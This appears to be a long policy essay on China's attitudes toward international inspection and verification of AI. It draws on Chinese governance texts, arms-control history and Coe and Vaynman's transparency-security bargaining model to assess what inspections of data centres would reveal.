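In its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs set out principles that later Chinese texts repeat. It said that all countries, whatever their size or social system, should have an equal right to develop AI, and that suppliers should respect the sovereignty of the countries they sell to and obey their laws. It also opposed disrupting the AI supply chain through "unilateral coercive measures", a phrase Chinese officials often use for American sanctions and export controls. Sovereignty here means protection from foreign products and pressure, and the initiative does not discuss foreign inspectors.

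The initiative asked developers to build AI that can be "reviewed, monitored, and traced", but did not say who would review it. Inside China the state already reviews AI, and since August 2023 it has required companies to submit many public chatbots for a security assessment. Records kept for Chinese regulators could also help foreign inspectors, but only if Beijing agreed to share them. The ministry supported UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI and favoured decisions by consensus. If such an institution could send inspectors only by consensus, China could block any visit to its own sites.

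The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), published that July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, contains more practical proposals. One is for unified standards for computing power. These are meant to help countries build infrastructure, but two governments would need something similar before they could agree to cap training runs. Another is for a platform on which countries would recognise each other's safety assessments. Each government would then rely on the other's testers, which is almost the opposite of inspection.

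At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, reports that eight more joined soon afterwards. SESEC lists WAICO's priorities as training and technology for developing countries, matching AI suppliers with buyers, and support for the UN, and does not include checking what members do. WAICO's council can create new bodies, so it could add monitoring later. But the United States is not a member and most members have limited AI capabilities, so inspections within WAICO would miss most of the important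 laboratories outside China.

In his speech to the Shanghai conference on 17 July, Xi (2026, *Full text*) called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". He asked countries to agree on a global governance framework "at an early date" and urged them to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a complaint that Chinese officials usually direct at American export controls. He did not mention inspection or verification.

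| Text | Sovereignty | Oversight | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiative, October 2023 | Suppliers obey local law; equal right to develop AI | Testing by level of risk; traceable systems | None; supports UN talks on an international institution |
| Action plan, July 2025 | Respect for sovereignty as a general principle | Risk assessments; traceability of AI services | None; mutual recognition of safety assessments |
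| WAICO agreement, July 2026 | Respect for members' sovereignty | Cooperation to reduce risks | None among its priorities |
| Xi's speech, July 2026 | No country's security placed above others' | Laws, monitoring and early warning | None; a framework based on consensus |

### What human control means

Chinese officials use "control" to mean several different things. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, explains in DigiChina's *Forum* discussion of Xi's speech that "controllability" has long been a theme of Chinese AI policy and can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A ban on a chatbot's political answers and a rule requiring banks to use Chinese chips could both count as keeping AI controllable.

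China's defence ministry has used the phrase "human control" more narrowly. In March 2026 its spokesman Jiang Bin said that all relevant weapon systems must stay under human control, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). He was answering a question about reports that the US Department of War had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, so his remark also criticised Washington.

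Xi's speech added the phrase "loss of control". Arcesati believes this was his first known reference to that risk in AI specifically, and she thinks he meant that AI systems might behave in ways their makers did not intend. But she doubts that China's leaders share many Western researchers' worry that a superintelligent system could threaten human survival. An essay in the Communist Party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, used human control in a broader sense that included preserving human judgement and power. Another contributor, Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, thinks Beijing has taken safety more seriously as Chinese models have approached the frontier, but still imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models.

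Each meaning of human control would need a different check. Inspectors would need to test the model to learn whether an AI system could escape its operators, while for a weapon they would want to see how officers approve its targets. If control means that the Chinese state can supervise AI in China, the government could regard its own supervision as sufficient proof. Beijing can therefore keep endorsing human control without accepting that anyone else should check it.

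### The answer to calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called on companies to slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. Two days later Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reports that he also called for "open and inclusive development". According to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*, the question he was answering also raised concerns that a Chinese lead in AI could be dangerous. So Guo rejected the case for slowing down, but he did not say that China would refuse a slowdown that bound everyone equally.

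The Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, more bluntly accused Amodei of trying to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and preserve American dominance. Mint reports that China's cyberspace regulator had meanwhile updated its AI safety framework, which stresses the need to monitor whether the technology could exceed people's ability to control it. The government thus acknowledges the danger but distrusts the proposed remedy, partly because the people proposing it run companies that compete with Chinese ones.

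The clearest Chinese demand for checks came from a social media account rather than a ministry. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that on 30 August Yuyuantantian, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, demanded that the United States prove its AI companies faced the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before any "substantive" talks. Washington could demand the same proof in return, and either government could provide it without giving the other's officials access to its companies. The two governments agreed to open a dialogue less than a month later, when the United States had no such audit law, so the post was probably a bargaining position rather than a fixed condition.

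### The search of the Yinhe

China's most bitter experience of inspection began in July 1993, when American officials alleged that the Chinese container ship Yinhe was carrying thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride to Iran. Both chemicals have ordinary industrial uses but can also help make mustard gas and nerve agents. China denied the allegation. American warships followed the ship, which waited in international waters for about three weeks because ports in the region would not receive it.

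The United States had no legal right to search the ship. A vessel on the high seas is normally under the authority of the country whose flag it flies, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which China had signed that January, did not enter into force until 1997. China eventually agreed to a search in Dammam, Saudi Arabia. Saudi and Chinese officials examined the cargo with American experts advising, and by 4 September they had found neither chemical. China demanded an apology and compensation. The United States refused, saying it had acted in good faith on credible intelligence.

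The Yinhe episode shows what China could tolerate under pressure and why it might resist next time. China accepted a search in a third country, led by Chinese officials and officials from that country, with the Americans in a secondary role. The search proved China right, but China received nothing and its accuser faced no penalty. The 1996 test-ban treaty partly addresses that grievance by letting its Executive Council charge a state for the cost of a frivolous or abusive inspection request and suspend its right to make others. A similar rule in an AI agreement would be a small burden on honest accusers and would give China some protection against another false accusation.

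### The vote threshold in the test-ban talks

In the negotiations for that treaty, from 1994 to 1996, China tried to make inspections hard to start. It wanted requests to rest on data from the treaty's own international sensor network, because it objected to inspections triggered by other countries' intelligence agencies. It also wanted each inspection to need approval from two-thirds of the 51-member Executive Council, while the United States wanted a lower threshold. They settled on 30 votes.

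Because an abstention has the same effect as a vote against, a suspected state can block an inspection if enough friendly or neutral members withhold their approval. It would need 26 such members under a simple majority of 26 votes, 18 under the two-thirds rule of 34 votes, and 22 under the compromise of 30 votes. China lost the argument about intelligence, because the treaty lets states use information from national technical means if they collected it in accordance with international law, including respect for sovereignty.

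Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless 31 of the Executive Council's 41 members vote to stop it. If half the members supported an inspection and the rest abstained, it would proceed under the chemical convention but not under the test-ban treaty. China accepted both rules within four years, so it evidently has no fixed position on inspection votes. It may have accepted different rules because the stakes differed. Inspectors looking for a nuclear explosion might have to search near China's nuclear test site, whereas most of its chemical plants are commercial.

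China signed the test-ban treaty in September 1996 but has not ratified it. The treaty has not entered into force, partly because the United States has not ratified it either, so the 30-vote rule for approving inspections has never been used. The veto in the 2025 draft US–Chinese agreement on AI would give China a stronger defence than it sought in 1996.

### Inspections that China accepts

China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and has since received hundreds of routine inspections, mostly because it has one of the world's largest chemical industries. These visits are the best evidence that foreign inspectors can work regularly in Chinese factories. They take place at declared sites under managed access, and China has the same duties as every other party.

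China is most welcoming to inspectors when their findings concern another country. Japanese forces abandoned large numbers of chemical shells in north-eastern China at the end of the Second World War, and the Chemical Weapons Convention makes Japan responsible for destroying them. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 7, 2026* (2026) describes a visit to disposal sites in Jilin province by the head of the organisation that runs the convention, the chair of its Executive Council and diplomats from 12 countries. The visitors were invited, and their trip drew attention to a Japanese obligation, so it is weak evidence of how China would treat inspectors who suspected China of a violation.

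China has also let foreign officers inspect some of its soldiers. In 1997 it agreed with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan to limit forces within 100 kilometres of their shared borders, and the parties have since inspected one another's border troops. The other parties were friendly neighbours, so the agreement is a better model for Chinese cooperation with Russia than with the United States. It also left out nuclear forces.

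### Nuclear talks and the argument over openness

The Korea Times reports that China has consistently rejected nuclear arms reduction talks with Washington and Moscow on the grounds that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. In 2025 China had roughly 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each had more than 5,000, including retired ones. In 2020 Fu Cong, then head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, said that China would gladly join talks if the United States came down to China's level. In July 2024 China suspended its arms control consultations with the United States over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

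Xi called for the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to Gulf News' *Trump, Xi, Putin reaffirm nuclear war's catastrophic stakes at Shenzhen summit*. Like Gromyko in 1946, he could support abolition without first opening his country's weapons sites to inspectors.

Chinese officials and scholars have long argued that openness favours the stronger side. Wu Riqiang, a Chinese arms control scholar, wrote in 2013 that China's nuclear deterrent depended on an enemy's uncertainty about whether it could destroy every Chinese weapon. If a country has 100 missiles and an attacker can destroy 95 per cent of those it can locate, five survive when the attacker knows where all of them are, and 43 survive when 40 are hidden. A country with 1,000 missiles could reveal every one and still have 50 left after such an attack. The same duty to report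 might therefore leave only the smaller country unable to retaliate.

The United States replies that no country can trust restraint it cannot see. In 2020 Marshall Billingslea, the American arms control envoy, accused China of building up its nuclear forces behind a "Great Wall of secrecy". The following year American researchers studying commercial satellite images found about 300 new missile silos under construction in northern and western China. China had not announced them, so other governments had to guess how many missiles they would hold and whether China still intended to keep a small force. A cautious rival assumes the worst and builds more weapons, which makes China less secure too.

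Both arguments are sound, but they support different kinds of checks. China has good reason to keep the locations of its mobile missiles secret, but much less reason to hide how many it has, since knowing the total would not help an attacker find them. Declaring the total would partly address the American complaint, although the United States would still want some way to verify it.

For AI, it is less clear which side is stronger. China has fewer advanced chips, and a register of its data centres would show the size of the gap, but its models are much closer to American ones. According to Bloomberg Intelligence figures in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), the best Chinese models were about 3 per cent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores in October 2026, compared with 15 per cent earlier in the year. A government that expects to catch up has less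 reason to think that openness would keep it in second place.

Chinese laboratories might have less to fear from espionage because several of them publish the weights of their best models, so an inspector would gain nothing by copying them. Training methods and military systems would still be worth stealing, however, and Chinese companies may publish less in future. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, notes in DigiChina that the rising cost of training makes paid, closed models more tempting, although Xi's speech still endorsed open source.

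### Chinese scholars and policy institutes

Some Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. In September 2024 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, joined Western researchers at a meeting in Venice. The group called for research into methods that would let states verify safety claims made by developers and possibly by other states. The proposal did not commit any government to admitting inspectors.

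Chinese policy institutes also follow the debate about slowing AI development. An analysis from Fudan University describes Anthropic's proposal that leading laboratories coordinate a slowdown or pause to let safety research catch up, and notes the strict limits Anthropic attached to it. MIRI, which published the 2025 draft agreement, collects official Chinese texts and experts' warnings about dangerous AI in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI wants an agreement, so it has reason to read these hopefully, and a scholar's warning about deceptive models is not evidence that the government would open a data centre to inspectors.

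Other scholars emphasized trade more. After the Shenzhen summit, He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told Global Times (2026) that the United States needed to take concrete steps to address the friction it had caused, including its new restrictions on remote access to chips. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University wanted officials on both sides to put the leaders' understandings into practice. Neither discussed inspections. Bloomberg, as cited by Mint, found that Chinese AI executives had generally not advocated slowing development for safety, so the government faces less pressure from its industry than Washington does.

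American analysts who follow China expect progress to start with steps far short of inspection. At a Brookings Institution event in October 2026, which China Daily covered, Kyle Chan proposed that the two governments begin by sharing limited information about AI incidents. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis rejected arms control as a framework for now, because the two sides perceive the risks differently and lack the data such talks would need. Chan also stressed that official talks matter because they need approval from the top in Beijing. Soviet scientists could invite American seismologists in 1986 because Gorbachev had already accepted on-site inspection, and Chinese scientists who want to test verification methods with Americans would probably need similar permission from their leaders.

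## Why monitoring that reassures one side can endanger the other

Wu Riqiang worries that openness would expose a small nuclear force, and Soviet diplomats and CIA analysts had similar fears in the 1950s. The American political scientists Coe and Vaynman built a general theory on this conflict between proving compliance and keeping secrets, which they call the transparency–security trade-off.

In 2016 the world spent about $2.7 trillion, or 2.2 per cent of its output, on armed forces. Much of this spending cancels out, because rivals who both arm may end up no stronger relative to each other. They could keep the same balance more cheaply by agreeing to arm less, yet they rarely do.

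Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete, because a government can show what it is building by letting its rival look. If inspectors could catch any violation at once, neither side would need to trust the other. Fear of cheating gives states a reason to demand inspections, so it does not explain why states refuse them.

### The bargaining model

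The model has two states. The monitored state can try to build new weapons, and the monitor wants to prevent this. They dispute something they can divide, such as territory or influence, which is worth one unit in each period.

In every period the monitor either offers a division or takes costly action, which could mean invasion, air strikes, sanctions, support for a coup or an arms build-up of its own. Coe and Vaynman treat all of these actions as conflict. If the monitor makes an offer, the monitored state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept. Rejection also leads to conflict. If the monitored state accepts, it can still try to arm in secret, which costs something and may fail. Both sides will know if the attempt succeeds, but a failed attempt may go unnoticed.

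Without an agreement, the monitored state tries to arm, because new weapons would force the monitor to make better offers. It also keeps inspectors out, because they might learn something that would help the monitor in a conflict. Coe and Vaynman point out that the state is not trying to hide its plans, since both sides expect it to arm. The monitor then either tolerates the arming or acts before it succeeds.

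Under an agreement, the monitored state does not arm, and in return it receives a larger share of what is in dispute than its strength would win. If the monitor catches it cheating, the generous offers stop. The agreement is "closed" if the monitor relies on its own satellites and spies, and "open" if the monitored state also admits inspectors or cooperates in some other way.

### The two conditions

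An open agreement has to be transparent enough that cheating does not pay. In simplified notation, this transparency requirement is:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − P) − k

The right-hand side is the monitored state's expected gain from one secret attempt to arm, which has cost k and succeeds with probability λ. N is the value of conflict to that state once it has armed, and P is its payoff if the monitor catches and punishes it. The discount factor δ is the present value of one unit received in the next period.

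The left-hand side is what the monitored state risks losing. S is the surplus, the value the agreement saves by preventing conflict, and the most the monitor can offer as a reward for compliance. The monitor detects a failed attempt with probability τ. The reward ends if the attempt succeeds, or if it fails and the monitor notices, so the term in square brackets is the total chance of losing it.

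The agreement also has to be safe for the monitored state. The security requirement is:

1 + δM − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)C] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

M is what conflict is worth to the monitor while its inspectors have access, and C is what the monitored state gets if there is no agreement. The right-hand side is the total value of the disputed thing over all periods. The left-hand side adds up what the two states could secure by abandoning the agreement. The monitor could exploit what its inspectors had learned, and the monitored state could expel them and arm openly. The 1 is the value of the current period, which the states have already divided. If the left-hand side is larger, no division can satisfy both states, and one will leave.

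Giving inspectors more access can make cheating riskier for the inspected state, but it can also make conflict more attractive to the state doing the monitoring.

### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose that δ is 0.9, so the disputed thing is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 units. Each attempt to arm costs 0.1 and succeeds with probability 0.3. Conflict is worth 5.5 to the monitor and 2.5 to the monitored state, or 6.5 to the monitored state once it has armed. Conflict destroys 2 of the 10 units, so S is 2. With these numbers, the monitor in the model would choose conflict over letting its rival arm, which makes C equal to 2.5.

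Without access, the monitor detects a failed attempt 10 per cent of the time. The left-hand side of the transparency requirement is 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) × 2, or about 0.67, and the right-hand side is 0.9 × 0.3 × 4 − 0.1, or 0.98. Because the left-hand side is smaller, cheating is worthwhile and a closed agreement is impossible.

Suppose the monitored state now admits inspectors, and each unit of added detection shifts c units of conflict value from that state to the monitor. If c is 1 and detection rises from 0.1 to 0.5, conflict becomes worth 5.9 to the monitor and 2.1 to the monitored state. The table shows how the two requirements change with c.

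| Conflict value shifted per unit of detection (c) | Least detection that deters cheating | Most detection that is safe | Agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.42 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.56 | Barely |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.40 | No |

When c is 3, inspectors good enough to deter cheating make conflict worth 7.6 to the monitor. The monitor would therefore want at least 7.6 of the 10 units, leaving at most 2.4 for the monitored state. That state would refuse, because it could get about 3.6 by expelling the inspectors and arming. The minimum detection needed to deter cheating also rises with c, because a monitor that expects to do well in a conflict keeps more for itself and has less left to reward compliance.

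Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections reveal nothing useful in a conflict, some agreement is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat and even if detection is imperfect. The proof assumes that periods are short, so neither side can get far before the other reacts. In the example, if an attempt to build the weapon succeeded more than about 53 per cent of the time, even perfect detection would not deter cheating, because the weapon would too often be ready before the other side could respond. This could matter for AI if one secret training run were enough to produce a decisive model.

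The severity of the trade-off depends partly on what the agreement limits. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb, with a ban on turning it into weapons. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and slow, so inspectors could watch them without seeing much else. Weapons work is quick and can pass for ordinary explosives testing, so inspectors would need access to many military bases. In a version of their model where both states can arm, a severe trade-off for either one is enough to prevent an agreement.

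### Warships, armies and aircraft between the wars

The 1920s and 1930s are a good test of the theory, because the same governments agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. The Washington treaty of 1922 and the London treaty of 1930 capped the size, guns and total tonnage of these ships without providing for inspectors. The ships took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty wrote in 1932 that inspection was "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or checking the size of their guns. Spies might miss a ship that was slightly too heavy, but the Admiralty expected to notice any large excess.

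Armies and air forces were harder to monitor, because a country with conscription could quickly call up trained men and civil aircraft factories could switch to building military planes. Inspection could have worked, since British and French officials agreed that Allied supervision of German disarmament after the First World War had been effective. France insisted on similar inspections for any new agreement on land or air forces.

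Britain refused inspections because inspectors would have discovered how little war material it had. Ministers worried about France as well as their enemies. Britain had promised in the Treaty of Locarno to help defend France against Germany, and the French might stop believing the promise if they saw what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". American officials feared that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

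Another possible explanation is that governments wanted to limit offensive weapons and keep defensive ones. Coe and Vaynman found little support for it in the conference transcripts and British and American records they read. Delegations argued about which weapons were offensive, but each tended to call the ones it relied on defensive.

The theory is better at explaining which weapons the treaties covered than how the treaties ended. Japan abandoned the naval limits in the mid-1930s, although battleships were as easy to count as before. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to political change, which their model leaves out.

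Their other cases are Iraq, where they judge the trade-off too severe for any agreement, and the Cold War, which produced both a closed agreement (SALT I) and an open one (the INF Treaty).

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of all military spending in the past two centuries. They claim only that a severe trade-off sometimes arose in each setting, so the 40 per cent is not an estimate of the spending it caused. Because the trade-off arose in these settings, they infer that it is probably responsible for a substantial share of all failures to control arms.

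### Other explanations for failure

Many scholars of the Cold War blame domestic politics, especially hawks who rejected any treaty the Soviet Union would accept. Coe and Vaynman reply that if monitoring did not endanger the inspected side, a government could have agreed to as much inspection as its most sceptical officials wanted. This argument works for hawks who feared cheating, but not for opponents who wanted the weapons themselves. More inspectors would not have persuaded America's military chiefs to give up underground tests in 1963.

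A government that expects to win an arms race may also refuse an agreement to stop it. Coe and Vaynman answer that such a government should still prefer a deal that locks in its superiority, because a deal would do so more cheaply than a race. But the weaker side would have to accept permanent inferiority, as the Soviet Union would have done under the 1964 freeze. In their model, the stronger side offers concessions on other issues in return. It is hard to imagine what the United States could offer China for a permanent lead in AI, particularly if both governments believe that the leader will dominate everything else.

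In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025), a former Pentagon official, blames hostile intentions. He argues that the United States wants to preserve the existing international order while China and Russia want to overturn it. In his view, greater transparency would not change their aims, and so would not make them accept meaningful limits. He cites the strategist Colin Gray's saying that arms control works best when countries need it least, and notes that the greatest Soviet build-up of large missiles able to destroy American forces came after the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

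The model already includes opposed aims, since whatever one state gains from the dispute the other loses. They can still agree because arming costs them both. Hostility also cannot explain why the same rivals limited battleships but not bombers. The Soviet build-up after 1972 fits Coe and Vaynman's account as well as Trachtenberg's, because SALT I did not limit warheads, which satellites could not count. Trachtenberg's case is stronger when a government wants something its rival cannot offer in part, and when explaining why agreements end, as the naval treaties did.

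The last explanation is that monitoring costs too much. Coe and Vaynman accept that a high enough cost could prevent an agreement, but they leave the expense out of their model because they think it is usually negligible compared with the cost of arming or war. The INF inspections, which the United States expected to cost roughly $120 million a year, support this view.

### Measuring severity in advance

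Explaining failed talks by a severe trade-off is circular unless there is some way to judge severity other than the failure itself. Coe and Vaynman rely mostly on what officials thought at the time. Some of this evidence predates the outcome, such as the CIA's 1951 estimate of what each side would learn from inspections. But officials disagree. In 1986 Akhromeev and Shevardnadze judged similar inspections of the same army, and only Akhromeev thought them dangerous. Leaders who want an agreement may also persuade themselves that its inspections are safe, so the perceived trade-off may partly result from the politics it is supposed to explain.

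*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) offers a more independent measure, based on the technology rather than on what officials believed. Vaynman and Volpe ask how easily an outsider can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, which depends on its appearance, how countries develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it. They also ask how widely armed forces and businesses use the technology, because an inspector who examines a widely used one may learn about many other things. They applied these tests to 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed over time, giving 29 cases.

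| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. Few obstacles to agreement | 16 cases, including aircraft and warships. Agreements rely on intelligence or restrict inspectors' access |
| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. Agreements need intrusive inspections, which states can tolerate | 5 cases, including cyber weapons and drones. A "dead zone" for agreements |

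Space technology moved from the group best suited to arms control to the group least suited to it. In 1967 the superpowers agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, and American officials were confident they could spot a violation without inspectors. By the late 1970s satellites did many military and commercial jobs, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, while the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections might disclose too much about American space systems. The last of these talks overlapped with the INF Treaty, so bad relations alone cannot explain why they failed.

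The measure still has weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe applied a standard set of criteria, but they already knew how each negotiation had ended. Only two cases fall in the most favourable group. In the group that should allow agreements with intrusive inspections, three of the six cases produced none, although two of these are weak tests of the theory because states had other reasons not to want limits. The main exception in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections and did not stop the Soviet programme.

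Vaynman and Volpe also explain SALT I differently from Coe and Vaynman, although Vaynman worked on both papers. In 1962 American intelligence reported that the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the military. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union kept its military missiles in silos and launched larger space rockets from well-known sites, so analysts could tell them apart. They attribute SALT I to this change rather than to better satellites. The explanations are compatible, since the United States needed satellites to see the silos, but they could lead to different predictions for a new technology.

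They expect efforts to control AI to meet "insurmountable challenges". Military and civilian systems will probably look alike from outside, and inspectors who examined the software closely enough to tell them apart might learn about many other weapons and products. They suggest that governments limit how states use AI instead of which AI systems they possess, because others can observe the effects of an action. They acknowledge that a government could then respond only after the damage is done. That would be a poor safeguard against an AI system whose first serious failure might be catastrophic.

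Their forecast is less of a problem for a cap on all large training runs, civilian and military, because inspectors would not have to decide which kind a run was. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the 1930s, when governments could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles. Compliance would have been easy to observe, but people would have lost the benefits of cars and lorries. A cap on training runs would also sacrifice some civilian benefits, and inspectors would still enter data centres that serve many other customers.

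### Ways to ease the trade-off

Coe and Vaynman's most direct remedy is a third party that inspects the site and tells the other side only whether the state is complying. In the worked example this would bring c close to zero, so detection of 0.35 would be enough. But both governments would have to trust the third party to report violations and keep everything else secret. The CIA's penetration of the UN teams in Iraq gave other governments reason to doubt that an international body could do this.

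Better sensors can help by letting states watch one another without letting anyone in. Coe and Vaynman also expect open societies to reach agreements more easily with each other than with closed ones, but this does little to ease an agreement with China.

Negotiators can also accept incomplete monitoring. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran opened reactors and centrifuge plants to inspectors, but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Critics called the omission a loophole. Coe and Vaynman argue that access to the bases might have given the United States a list of targets, and that Iran might have rejected a deal that required such access. Iran had reason to worry about targeting. In June 2025 the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites that the IAEA had inspected for years, although their locations were already public.

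Better technology does not always ease the trade-off. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman, 2021) argues that a monitoring tool is safer for the host if both sides can limit what it collects and prove that the limit works. Human inspectors only partly meet this test. The host can choose their route and confiscate their notes, but it cannot stop them from looking around or check what they remember. A fixed camera is easier to control because the two sides can agree on its view and resolution.

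AI could make this problem worse than human inspectors do. It could help a government analyse satellite images and inspection data much faster and so catch more violations. But the inspected country would not know what its rival's software could infer from a few harmless-looking measurements, so it would not know what to hide. The rival could reassure it by revealing how the software worked, but the software might itself be a military secret. An American offer to use AI to check Chinese data centres could therefore make China less willing to admit inspectors, even if they collected no more data than before.

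## What an AI inspection would reveal and how to reveal less

If the United States and China agreed to cap the size of training runs, inspectors checking a data centre would need to know how many chips it holds, how they are connected, and whether any group of them is training a model above the cap. A company could reveal most of this without much harm. But the same machines hold its models and its customers' files, and an inspector who looks closely enough to rule out a banned run may see those as well.

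### What a rival would gain

A model's weights would be the most valuable thing for an inspector to copy. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if its laboratories could not follow American work so closely. A Chinese inspector who copied the best American model could close the remaining gap in one visit, although China would still need enough chips to run it. American inspectors would gain much less from Chinese weights, since anyone can already download several of the best Chinese models. Inspectors can check a cap on computing without the weights, but they would need the weights, or a machine that runs them, to confirm the results of a safety test.

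Training methods are worth nearly as much and are harder to protect, because an inspector can remember a method and a search at the exit can't prevent that. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese laboratories already do more with the same chips by using efficiency gains that American laboratories have proven. A method that halves the computing needed for a given result helps a rival as much as doubling its stock of chips. Under a cap, the method would also let the rival build a stronger model without breaking the rules.

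Customers' data would be of little use to a rival's AI programme but very useful to its intelligence services, because companies and government offices give chatbots confidential material. Inspectors might ask to see some of this data, since the simplest way for a company to prove that its chips are serving customers could be to show the customers' requests. A leak would hurt people who had no say in the agreement, including some in other countries.

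A rival could learn most from a brief look at military and intelligence work. Daley points out that one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes at once. A rival that knew which buildings house the secret work would know where to direct its spies, or its missiles in a war.

The layout of a site is less sensitive, since satellites already show where the large data centres are. But inspectors could learn which power line or cooling plant the site cannot run without, and how its guards and networks protect it, which would help a thief or saboteur. Visits to many sites would also show how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

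Daley warns that a series of routine reports on chip use may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival could also store the reports and analyse them again years later with better software.

### Missiles and data centres

The INF Treaty is the most successful example of intrusive inspection between rivals, but AI differs from the missiles it banned in most important respects.

| Feature | Medium-range missiles in 1987 | Large-scale AI training |
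|---|---|---|
| Civilian use | None | The same chips serve companies, scientists and armed forces |
| Sites | 130 Soviet and 31 American sites in the first inspections | A few giant data centres, and many smaller ones that could work together |
| Speed of cheating | Slow, because crews had to practise and test-fire | Months for a large run, and less as chips accumulate |
| Ownership | Governments held the weapons | Companies own most of the chips and models |
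| Copying | A rival still had to build the missile | A copied model works at once on a rival's chips |

The biggest problem is that permitted and banned work do not differ physically. American inspectors in Votkinsk could identify a banned missile by the length of one stage. *If you can't trust then verify*, a forum post, contrasts this with an agreement that would let each side use its computers for some tasks but not others. Inspectors would have to judge how the computers were being used, and the operator could stop a banned task before they arrived.

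AI is easier to monitor when it depends on large data centres. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful public model, on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. The company could not have hidden the Texas data centre it used. But Scher and Thiergart expect that a government breaking an agreement would spread the work over many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. Twenty such sites would have about as many chips as the Texas run used. If the chips were H100s, each site would be smaller than the 10,000 or so chips that intelligence services could probably find. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a summary of *How to Catch a GPU* by its authors, warns that active concealment may raise that threshold.

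Countries can also become able to cheat faster while they comply with an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a pause in which the United States and China stop training more capable models but keep acquiring chips. The more chips a government has when it breaks the agreement, the sooner it catches up with the frozen frontier, even if its models start equally far behind. Suppose a country needs 160 days to train a model at the frontier and doubles its stock of chips every year. After three years, the same run takes 20 days. Inspections every two months would be adequate at first but nearly useless by then. The countries would have to accept more frequent checks each year or limit the number of chips.

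Private ownership adds people who can obstruct inspections. The INF inspectors mostly visited military bases, whose commanders had to obey orders. Daley notes that under an AI agreement, governments would make the promises, but laboratories, cloud companies and chip makers would do much of the work of keeping them, and each has its own secrets to protect.

Daley places AI computing between missile silos, which are fixed and easy to see, and biotechnology, where the same tank may produce beer, vaccines or germs for weapons. Where it falls between the two depends partly on engineering, because some designs would let inspectors check the chips without seeing much else.

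### Counting chips and limiting their connections

The most intrusive inspections would show inspectors almost everything. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection", under which inspectors would work alongside a company's staff, question them and search its internal data, perhaps with the company's own AI agents. This needs no new technology and would make a training run very hard to hide, but it would also expose most of the secrets described above to a rival. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) instead calls for methods that are "trusted, visible, and confidential". The last two aims conflict, because making compliance visible tends to reveal other things.

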